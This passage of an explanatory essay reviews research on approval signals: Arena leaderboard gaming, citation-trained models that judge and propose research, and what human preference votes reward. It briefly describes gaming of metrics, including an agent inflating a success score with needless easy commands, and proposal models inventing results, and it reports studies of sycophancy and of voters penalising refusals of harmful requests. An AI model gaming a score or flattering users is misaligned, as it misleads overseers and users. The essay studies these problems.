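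Singh and colleagues estimated that advantage by training three copies of a model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from Arena users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
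| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard without improving scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LMArena pointed out that a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result may not hold for human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation might not hold for models trained specifically to do well on such questions. The gain may also reflect a real improvement that MMLU doesn't measure, since a model that has seen more of the questions people ask may answer them better.

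Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena now makes money from testing models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluations had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

Arena has since adopted some of the recommended changes. Before the dispute, it had already introduced a ranking that corrects for answer length and formatting (LMSYS, 2024). According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested before release now keeps a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. Developers who want a score listed before release must confirm in writing that they will release the same model. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and shows the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold.

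But developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw the ones that do badly. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and limit developers to perhaps three versions at a time. Small gains matter more when competition is close. In early September 2026 the top ten models all scored between 1,492 and 1,507, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings. Even a temporary 11-point advantage would cover most of that range.

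### Can competition improve the work?

Competing for approval can also make people do better work. Fong and Wilhite acknowledge that pressure to publish can lead researchers to work harder and produce better papers. LMArena's operators make a similar argument about private testing in a statement quoted by The Decoder, calling it "a positive thing" if it helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

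Competition for approval can leave users better off even when it makes the signal less accurate. Suppose a programmer spends 10 hours a week on a free tool. Once stars count towards a promotion, she spends 14 hours, 3 of them on advertising. Her users benefit because the tool itself now gets 11 hours of work. But if other programmers advertise more or less than she does, star counts become a worse guide to whose tool is best. Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that a weaker link between a measure and a goal doesn't imply a worse overall outcome.

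The argument is convincing when the easiest way to win approval also helps other people, as writing clearly or documenting software usually does, but it fails when people can easily get approval without improving anything. For example, an author can buy 50 citations with almost no effort, and the padded reference lists make the citing papers slightly worse.

Private testing of AI models can help a developer find a version that people like, but users may gain little from it. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users because they didn't find it that good. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released.

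### What competition does to training data

Approval data collected before approval was worth much differs from data collected afterwards. A reward model trained on GitHub stars from 2020 would learn mainly from real users, while one trained on stars from 2024 would also learn to favour whatever projects with bought stars had in common, unless its developers filtered those stars out. Filtering helps, but sellers change their methods when they learn how bought stars are detected.

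Using only older records doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a reward model correctly learns from them that good software tends to have long documentation. If developers then start adding pages of generated text to raise their scores, the scores will be wrong even though people gave every star in the training data honestly. For citations, a clean earlier period would be hard to find because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, evaluators have relied on them for at least four decades.

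A model that scores work also becomes a target for people who want high scores. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking based on reward models trained on millions of its users' votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Human voters may notice a trick and stop rewarding it, but a reward model will keep rewarding it until someone retrains the model. Developers who can query such a model, or train a similar one on the votes that Arena publishes, can also test thousands of answers in private. When an AI reviews scientific papers, an author with access to a similar model can likewise keep revising a draft until its score rises.

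Measuring what a system does avoids some of these problems. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an October 2026 change to a score for AI agents that measures the share of their commands that fail. Flattery can't improve this score because no one votes on it, but an agent could still improve it by running many easy commands that it doesn't need.

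## What does a model trained on citation counts learn?

Citation counts are attractive training data despite these problems, because scientists produce them in every field and nobody has to pay annotators. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) uses them to train one model that judges research and another that proposes it. The paper defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and measures impact by the total number of citations a paper can expect. By that definition, any model that predicts citations well has good taste, but it may have learned little about merit, since fame and fashion also attract citations.

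### Training the judge

Tong and colleagues began with 2.1 million papers posted by the end of 2024 on arXiv, a site where scientists share papers, often before peer review. They paired papers that were in the same narrow field and had similar dates. They kept a pair only if the gap in citations was at least 8 and at least 30% of the higher count, so a pair with 20 and 12 citations qualified but a pair with 100 and 80 did not. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

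Scientific Judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt receives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

The table gives results for two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with about 4 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

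| Test | Pairs | 4B model, before and after training | 30B model, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen papers, all fields | 1,000 | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
| All fields, training on computer science only | 1,000 | 58.1% → 68.9% | 69.7% → 76.4% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 53.1% → 56.3% | 65.0% → 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
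| Online attention | 599 | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |

The judge gets a pair right only if it chooses the correct paper twice, with the order swapped the second time. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and always choosing the first paper would never succeed. The smallest model that Tong and colleagues trained went from 5.3% to 61.9%, so much of what it learned must have been to stop favouring one position. Less position bias may also explain some of the improvement in the larger models, and it would raise their scores on every test in the table.

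The main test also used clearer cases than the training data. In each pair, the more-cited paper had to have at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 81.6% on this test, almost as high as the 30B judge.

The papers from 2025 are a better test of prediction, because a model's training data may show which older papers became famous. The gains held up for papers posted between September and December 2025, after the release of both base models. On these 194 pairs, the 4B model improved from 68.6% to 80.4% and the 30B model from 69.6% to 81.4%. But Tong and colleagues counted the citations in July 2026, when the papers from 2025 were between about 7 and 18 months old. The test therefore measures early popularity, which may be a poor guide to the long-term impact that the definition requires.

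Some of the judge's skill carries over to new fields. Training on computer science alone raised the 30B model's accuracy in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% when the training data included physics. Some of that gap may be due to the amount of data rather than the field, because the computer science set had only about a tenth as many pairs. In biology, the 4B model got five more pairs right and the 30B model nine more, which is weak evidence of transfer.

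### Merit or general appeal?

The judge also predicted two signals it wasn't trained on well. The 30B version picked the paper with the higher ICLR review score 88.5% of the time, and the paper with more online attention 86.3% of the time. The attention scores come from Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research in social media, news, policy documents, patents and blogs.

A model that has learned to judge merit should be able to predict review scores, since reviewers try to reward good work. But reviewers may also favour fashionable topics and polished abstracts, and so may people who post about papers online. A model that had learned only what appeals to researchers would therefore do well at predicting both review scores and Altmetric's score, which tracks online attention. As Tong and colleagues acknowledge, Altmetric's score doesn't measure scientific quality, so predicting it is evidence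 that a model judges merit only if better papers also get more attention.

The review-score test was easy too. Tong and colleagues first removed the papers whose reviewers disagreed most or were least confident, then took papers from the top and bottom 10% by average score. The typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In one pair, the judge had to choose between a theoretical paper on graph neural networks with the highest possible score and a rejected paper on a sentiment dictionary for Amharic. It reasoned about which paper ICLR would accept, so the researchers apparently asked about acceptance instead of citations. The result shows that the trained model can predict reviewers' decisions in clear cases, but not that predicted citations and quality are the same thing.

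Tong and colleagues ran two further tests to rule out simple explanations. One used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and appeared in the same field and quarter. The other used 245 pairs from the same field and year whose titles and abstracts were rated similar in meaning by a model. Training improved accuracy on these tests by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

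The test with matched professors makes it unlikely that the judge merely recognises the kind of work that comes from well-known people and universities. The two papers can still differ in fame, because a professor may write one with students and another with a famous company. One paper may also be on a more fashionable topic. The test with matched topics reduces that problem, but with a typical similarity of 0.75 (identical texts would score 1), one paper may still take a more fashionable angle on the same subject. The two papers in this test can also come from laboratories of very different standing.

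Neither test controls for presentation. A catchy title, a claim of record-breaking results or a promise of free code could attract citations in any of these pairs. Some of these features may accompany merit, since free code is useful to other researchers, but a weak paper can also have a catchy title.

The tests also don't measure how much the judge relies on fame when an abstract gives clues to it. The judge could favour famous laboratories whenever an abstract identifies them, and use other clues when the laboratories are equally famous. One could test this by adding a famous product name to an abstract, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the judge's choice changes.

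The judge's written reasoning suggests that it uses such names. It mentioned Google's "brand power" when it correctly predicted that the company's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would get more citations than a paper about extracting structured information from text. In another pair, it chose a report on the language model Kimi k1.5 over a formally verified method in a smaller field, partly because reinforcement learning for language models was trending. Tong and colleagues commend this choice for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". That is right for predicting citations, but a judge of merit would sometimes have to prefer the rigorous niche paper.

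Other examples refer to usefulness. The judge favoured a 2010 physics paper because its method for identifying certain particles had become a standard tool, which is a good sign of merit. However, the model had probably learned this from texts written after the paper, so its choice did not require foresight. The reasons a model writes down may also differ from what determined its answer, so all of these examples are suggestive at best.

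### Proposing research that will be cited

Tong and colleagues then used the 4B judge as the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of a paper and proposes a follow-up study. It trained on 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025. For each one, the model writes eight ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other in 28 contests. An idea's reward is the share of its own seven contests that it wins:

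reward = wins / 7

An idea that wins five of its seven contests earns a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. The reward depends only on how an idea compares with the others in its group, so an idea can score well by being slightly more attractive than seven poor ones.

Three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) compared ideas from before and after training and picked the winner by majority vote. The trained 30B model won 81.5% of the time and the trained 4B model won 76.5%. For follow-ups to papers from later in 2025, they won 83.0% and 76.0%. Against ideas from the three evaluating models, the 30B model's average win rate rose from about 30% before training to 54% after.

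We can't conclude from these win rates that the ideas were better science. The researchers asked the three models which idea would get more citations if both appeared at the same time, and the judge had answered the same question during training. If citations partly reward fashion, both the training and the evaluation will favour fashionable ideas. The three models are good at predicting citations for real papers, where their majority vote matched the citation counts on 84.4% of pairs, but that figure doesn't apply directly to ideas from a model trained to make them look citable.

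Each idea is also written as a finished abstract, which often reports results that nobody obtained. In one abstract, the trained model proposes a new way to train reasoning models and claims that the method finds more correct answers without losing precision. Another claims success in live market simulations. The untrained model invents results too, so invented results alone don't explain the improvement, but the judge can't penalise a claim for being false. Gemini 3 Pro preferred one of the trained model's ideas partly because it was "better-branded".

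Most of the 30B model's improvement came from training it to satisfy an ordinary language model's guesses about what people will cite, rather than from citation data. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with the 4B judge as it was before it had learned from citations, the resulting 30B model still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. With the citation-trained judge, it won 81.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement.

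### When researchers carry out the ideas

Tong and colleagues list as a limitation that nobody carried out Scientific Thinker's ideas. An experiment on an earlier system suggests that carrying them out could change the verdict. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned research ideas in language processing to 43 experts. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human researchers had written 19. Each expert had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. Reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

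The table compares these scores with those that other reviewers had given the same ideas beforehand, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas as proposals, but lost that lead once there were results. Their scores fell significantly more on all four measures. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects, that difference could easily be due to chance. Scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly correlated, and for the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

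The experts who worked on human ideas spent an average of 113 hours on them, compared with 94 for AI ideas, which may explain part of the difference. The final scores are still a form of approval, although reviewers based them on experiments instead of proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind the models of late 2026 and was not trained to win predicted citations, so the size of the drop may not apply to Scientific Thinker. Still, Si and colleagues give a strong reason not to assume that an attractive proposal will succeed. Training a model to write attractive proposals could widen the gap.

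### Do researchers share one taste?

A citation count adds together the choices of people who may want different things from research. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn the preferences of individual scientists. Their system rates each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It starts from a general preference, roughly

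preference for A over B = sum of (weight × A's lead on each criterion) + special rules

and then adjusts the weights and rules to fit one person's choices. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 choices for the system to learn from and 10 more to test it. Two of them made opposite choices between the same proposals, so no single ranking could have satisfied both.

The system scored 0.693, where 1 would mean predicting every choice correctly in both orders, with confident choices counting for more. Without any personal adjustment it scored 0.680. When Fan and colleagues replaced the general preference with Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge and adjusted it in the same way, the score was 0.644. There were only 70 test choices, so the personal adjustment raised the score by the equivalent of about one choice and the citation-trained judge lowered it by about three, which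 is weak evidence that citations are a poor guide to what these researchers value. The disagreements are real, but the study is too small to show much about how well fifteen comparisons capture them.

The general preference came from a panel of language models that could see what happened after each proposal, including later citations, so it isn't an independent measure of merit either. An expert's choice between two proposals is a judgement made before anyone knows the results.

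If researchers disagree about what makes work valuable, a judge trained on citations learns a kind of average of their views, weighted toward people who publish more papers because they also give more citations. A small group that values rigorous proofs will have little effect on the judge if a larger group in the same field mostly cites new benchmarks.

### Popularity that models already know

Language models learn about popularity before anyone trains them on citation counts. Before such training, the 30B model could pick the more cited paper in 69.7% of pairs. This ability probably comes partly from how often names and topics appear in the model's pretraining data, the text from which it first learns language.

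Few developers publish their training data, but the makers of the OLMo models do. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched all 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of it for mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They then asked the models which of a pair was more popular and turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. The scores' average rank correlation with the number of mentions was 0.795 for the larger model and 0.737 for the smaller one.

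Wikipedia page views, which reflect public interest, had a correlation of 0.755 with the number of mentions. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' popularity judgments follow their training text more than public interest. The correlations don't fully establish this, because the study compared page views and the models' answers with mentions but not with each other. It also used only the most and least mentioned items in its sample, which raises the overall correlations. For the larger model, the correlation was 0.51 among the popular items and 0.31 among the obscure ones.

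The same process could affect a model that judges research, though the study didn't test scientific papers. A famous paper appears in thousands of later texts, so a model has many chances to learn that it matters. A paper posted after the model's release won't be in its training data, but the abstract may mention a familiar company or method. This is another way a model that sees no author names could still respond to features associated with fame.

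### Which papers do language models cite?

Language models also tend to choose well-known papers when they write reference lists. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o suggest 274,951 references for 10,000 papers and found that it consistently favoured highly cited work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models. The typical real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the same four fields.

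That comparison exaggerates the models' bias, because human authors also cite famous papers far more often than typical ones. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) made a fairer comparison, with the references that people chose. Across six models and 1,746 papers on language processing, it still found that the models cited popular papers too often. They also cited older papers more and were less critical of the work they cited. But they cited more work from outside the authors' social circles, so they may reduce the advantage of having well-connected friends.

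The evidence on the age of papers is mixed. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models favoured recent papers, short titles and prestigious journals. Their biases by gender, ethnicity and country were weaker than those in human citations.

A preference for highly cited papers could come from their fame or from their content. To separate the two, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, kept the titles and abstracts of 120 papers on one machine-learning technique, but replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. Eleven models each saw random sets of 30 papers and could cite at most ten from each set. The twelve papers each model cited most received between 23% and 30% of its citations, compared with about 16% if it had chosen at random.

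Even models from different companies largely chose the same papers to cite. They tended to favour papers on core methods over applied work. Rewording the abstracts barely changed one model's choices, so it was responding to the content and not to particular phrases. The invented surnames accounted for about 5% of the variation in how often that model cited each paper.

Eight experts who saw some of the same sets showed no shared preference, and the papers they chose most often got about as many citations as randomly chosen papers would. This seems to count against the idea that the models simply recognised good work. But one expert did 41 of the 53 sets, and picking ten papers from thirty abstracts is tedious, so people may not have chosen carefully. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models absorbed a consensus about what people cite or formed a common judgement from the abstracts.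 Either way, if many scientists rely on such models, future citation counts will partly reflect the models' preferences, and later models trained on those counts will learn them.

### A test that would decide

To find out whether a citation-trained judge recognises merit, researchers need pairs in which the more cited paper turned out to be less valuable. If the more cited paper is the more valuable one in 80% of pairs, a judge that always picks the more valuable paper will match the citation labels 80% of the time. So will a judge that picks the more cited paper 80% of the time regardless of value. Scientific Judge's real accuracy is close to 80%. But when the more cited paper is less valuable, the first judge always picks the more valuable paper, while the second picks it only 20% of the time.

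This test has to measure value by something other than approval, such as whether a finding replicated, whether other people could run the code or whether a proof passed a computer check. If citations mislead in a fifth of pairs, 500 checked pairs would include about 100 useful ones, enough to estimate the judge's success rate to within about ten percentage points. *A normative theory of luck* suggests looking for these pairs among papers with moderately high citation counts. In its model of how citations accumulate, such papers can be worse on average than less cited ones, because early luck can give a weak paper a moderately high count but seldom one of the highest.

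The replication checks should take place after the judge model's release, because otherwise its training data may include which famous findings failed. The papers in each pair should also address similar questions, since an obvious finding may replicate easily without being worth much. Researchers should run the same test on the model before its citation training. If it chooses the valuable paper less often after that training, citations have taught it to favor popularity over merit, even if its accuracy on the usual benchmark rose.

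Scientific Judge learned to predict which paper has more citations, so even a version that could judge merit perfectly should pick the more cited paper when asked about citations. Researchers could separately ask it which finding will hold up. But Scientific Thinker's rewards came from Scientific Judge's answers about citations, so those answers determine which ideas Scientific Thinker learns to propose.

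For the idea generator, researchers could repeat Si and colleagues' experiment with ideas from three versions of the model: the untrained one, the one rewarded by the ordinary judge and the one rewarded by the citation-trained judge. They would need to decide how to measure each project's success before the work begins, so that an exciting write-up couldn't make up for a failed experiment.

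## What do the human votes used to train chatbots reward?

People who compare two chatbot answers usually don't know which model wrote which, and they see no running total of other people's votes, so fame and herding should matter less than they do for citations or Reddit comments. But voters can still react to things other than merit, such as an answer's layout, its confident tone and whether it agrees with them.

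Most earlier researchers picked one trait, such as length or politeness, and tested whether voters preferred it, so they couldn't find preferences they hadn't thought to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that finds the traits in the data.

### From votes to named traits

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents what the text means. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ, but a person can't interpret it.

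A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. Because of this limit, each feature tends to capture one recognisable contrast. A feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of it and negative when the second does.

To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model then applies the description to 300 new pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these labels match the feature's values better than chance would explain.

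Only then do the votes come in. For each feature, the researchers fit

log odds(A wins) = constant + b × feature + c × difference in word count

so that b measures the feature's link with winning when length is held constant. They report the result as a change in win rate. A change of +19 points means that when two answers are equally long, the one with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time and the other about 40.5%.

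### What seven datasets reward

The table gives some of the largest or most telling effects, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Source | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors to the comparison site | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers recruited by Anthropic | Neutral tone without swearing (+14) | Helping with violent or illegal requests (−14); uncertain or evasive answers (−14) |
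| PRISM | Annotators encouraged to raise contentious topics | Informative answers of several sentences (+44) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48); emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | Upvotes in the Stanford dataset | Concise, direct advice (+31); anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance (+10) | Brief replies without substance (−12) |
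| PKU-SafeRLHF | A dataset about safety | Long, reflective answers (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | A mixture for training open models | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | Short, minimal answers (−34) |

Raters across datasets favour direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences vary by dataset. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters mark down refusals, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers prefer a model that avoids unethical requests. Developers often combine such datasets, so a reward model may be trained both to reward and to penalise the same behaviour.

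Votes can show whether people prefer a trait only if the answers they compare differ in that trait. If both answers in every pair were cautious, the votes couldn't show whether people like caution. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model told to express diverse values, so they differed more in content.

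Annotators in Community Alignment penalised sustainability, but the losing answers tended to raise the subject when nobody had asked about it, for instance by recommending second-hand clothes to someone who wanted an elegant outfit. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these votes could wrongly learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

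The names of the features are only approximate. On Reddit, a feature described as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote raises the win rate by 29 points, while another described as detailed replies with explanations lowers it by 10. The two features must differ in a way their names don't capture. These effects are correlations, but a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not the feature caused the votes.

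Some evidence suggests that the features reflect voters' actual reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active in the pair. For four randomly chosen inactive features, the figure was 33.3%.

### How much of the vote do these traits explain?

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model trained on the same votes. They used AUROC, the measure from the *VASTU* benchmark, on which guessing scores 0.5. For Arena, the share of the reward model's improvement over guessing that the features recovered was

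(0.700 − 0.5) / (0.716 − 0.5) = 93%

The share averaged 67% across datasets, and the lowest reported was 30%, for HH-RLHF. One reason may be that the features describe only the answers, while whether a clarifying question is welcome, for example, depends on what the user asked. When a related model also used the prompt, its predictions improved more on HH-RLHF than on average.

The reward model's own score of 0.716 is far from perfect, so both approaches leave a large part of voters' behaviour unexplained, and the 93% doesn't mean that style decides 93% of Arena votes. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might dominate those votes and embeddings probably don't capture it. Their results therefore describe what people prefer when there is no single right answer.

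### Reversing a thousand votes

Arena voters' dislike of refusals has consequences for safety. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had usually declined a toxic or sexual request while the other had complied, and people overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied.

A reward model trained on these votes chose the best answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had learned from the votes to prefer unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on mathematics, instruction following or the other skills in the test.

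This is a large gain from changing a small share of the votes, which came from two releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons. The model still failed most of the safety questions. Reversing the labels also replaces the users' judgement with the developer's, which is easy to defend when the request was dangerous but harder when the refusal was merely prudish.

The same reversal would change Arena's rankings. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. For comparison, 15 points separated the top ten models in September 2026.

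### Confidence and length

Voters often penalise uncertainty, but this depends on the topic. Evasive or uncertain answers did worse in HH-RLHF, and definitive ones gained 8 points on Reddit. In PRISM's conversations about subjects such as abortion and religion, people disliked answers that gave a definite opinion (−8) and disliked refusals to express any view even more (−14). They apparently wanted the model to engage with the question without ruling out other positions.

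As with hedging on Reddit, a reward model may learn to penalise even justified uncertainty. Movva and colleagues note that this fits earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

The regression adjusts for word count, so the figures above leave out most of the effect of length. Short answers still did badly in several datasets, with a 28-point penalty for one feature in PKU-SafeRLHF. This may mean that people want explanations, not just more words. But the adjustment assumes that each extra word has the same effect on the log odds, so some of the preference for length may remain in the estimate.

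### Do people vote for agreement?

Sycophancy is hard to measure in votes because a model should agree with users when they are right. Someone therefore has to decide whether each user was right before counting agreement as sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the first evidence that votes reward agreement with the user, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They described each pair of answers in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected the vote. With the other features held equal, people were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs and biases. They were also more likely to choose a truthful one. These two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

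*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied that conflict directly. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer won minus the share in which the less agreeable answer won.

| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
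|---|---|---|---|
| Winner more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Winner less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid claims about morality or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak and partly justified. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, agreement helped more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal one was invalid. Arena is worrying because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when users were wrong about morality or relationships. The gap on Arena also rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes cases to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

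The figures for particular kinds of claim are rough, because the researchers reported any group with more than 100 examples. They also depend on a language model's labels for who was right, though its labels for inappropriate agreement matched human judgements about 92% of the time. Most of the researchers worked at Meta, which trains chatbots and has an interest in showing that feedback isn't to blame.

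If most users in a dataset make valid claims, a reward model can predict votes well by rewarding agreement in general, without learning to check whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing the data with enough cases in which the user needs correcting.

Sycophancy is hard to separate from kindness in personal advice. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for advice of this kind in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they weren't more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *FIGS* (2026) objects that *ELEPHANT*'s scoring counts warmth as sycophancy. In one of its experiments, a language model wrote deliberately cold replies that passed *ELEPHANT*'s test, but most of them failed a separate test of appropriate validation. People who vote for a sympathetic answer may simply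 want sympathy, which an answer can offer without endorsing their view.

Votes also aren't the only source of sycophancy in chatbots. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

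This is good evidence that votes aren't the only cause, but they may still contribute. The models had already learned from example answers, and if earlier chatbots wrote some of those, the models may have picked up habits that the chatbots learned from votes. Also, none of the three models was trained using classic RLHF with a separate reward model, and stronger optimisation pressure could enlarge a small bias.

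### What happens when an AI takes your side?

Past votes can't show how an agreeable answer affects its reader. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel based on a Reddit post whose author other users had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a randomly assigned reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that tended either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement on scales from 1 to 7.

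| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Real quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed them, and those replies made them less willing to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those criticised by the reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those endorsed by it. A thumbs-up from an endorsed participant would have counted in favour of the endorsing reply, and the other person in the quarrel would not have rated it.

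Participants in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) didn't seem to notice the flattery, and rated the endorsing and critical AIs as equally objective. One reason may be that models seldom tell users outright that they are right. When a user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model replied that the behaviour seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

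Two changes that might have protected people made no clear difference. A neutral, machine-like style influenced their judgements about as much as a warm, human one. In the second experiment, some participants believed that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed it was a person trusted the writer more, but the reply influenced both groups about equally.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. Some of the difference may therefore exist because criticism made people more willing to apologise, rather than because endorsement made them less willing. In the real quarrels, nobody independently established who was at fault, so some participants may have deserved the support. Each participant rated only one kind of reply, without seeing the other. Voters who see both side by side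 might spot the flattery more easily, which could help explain why the preference for agreement in voting data is fairly weak.

### The voter's views and state of mind

Voters differ in what they reward. In Community Alignment, the effect of emphasising sustainability varied with annotators' politics and country, and the effect of spiritual or cultural reflections varied with their politics and education. Annotators disagreed most about format. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs to lists, but prose was the most heavily penalised feature overall, so a reward model trained on everyone's votes would favour lists even for that minority.

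The tasks also differed. Arena's visitors ask their own questions and choose the answer they like, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's focus on values may have led its annotators to judge more carefully. These differences could explain why agreement did so much better on Arena, but the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

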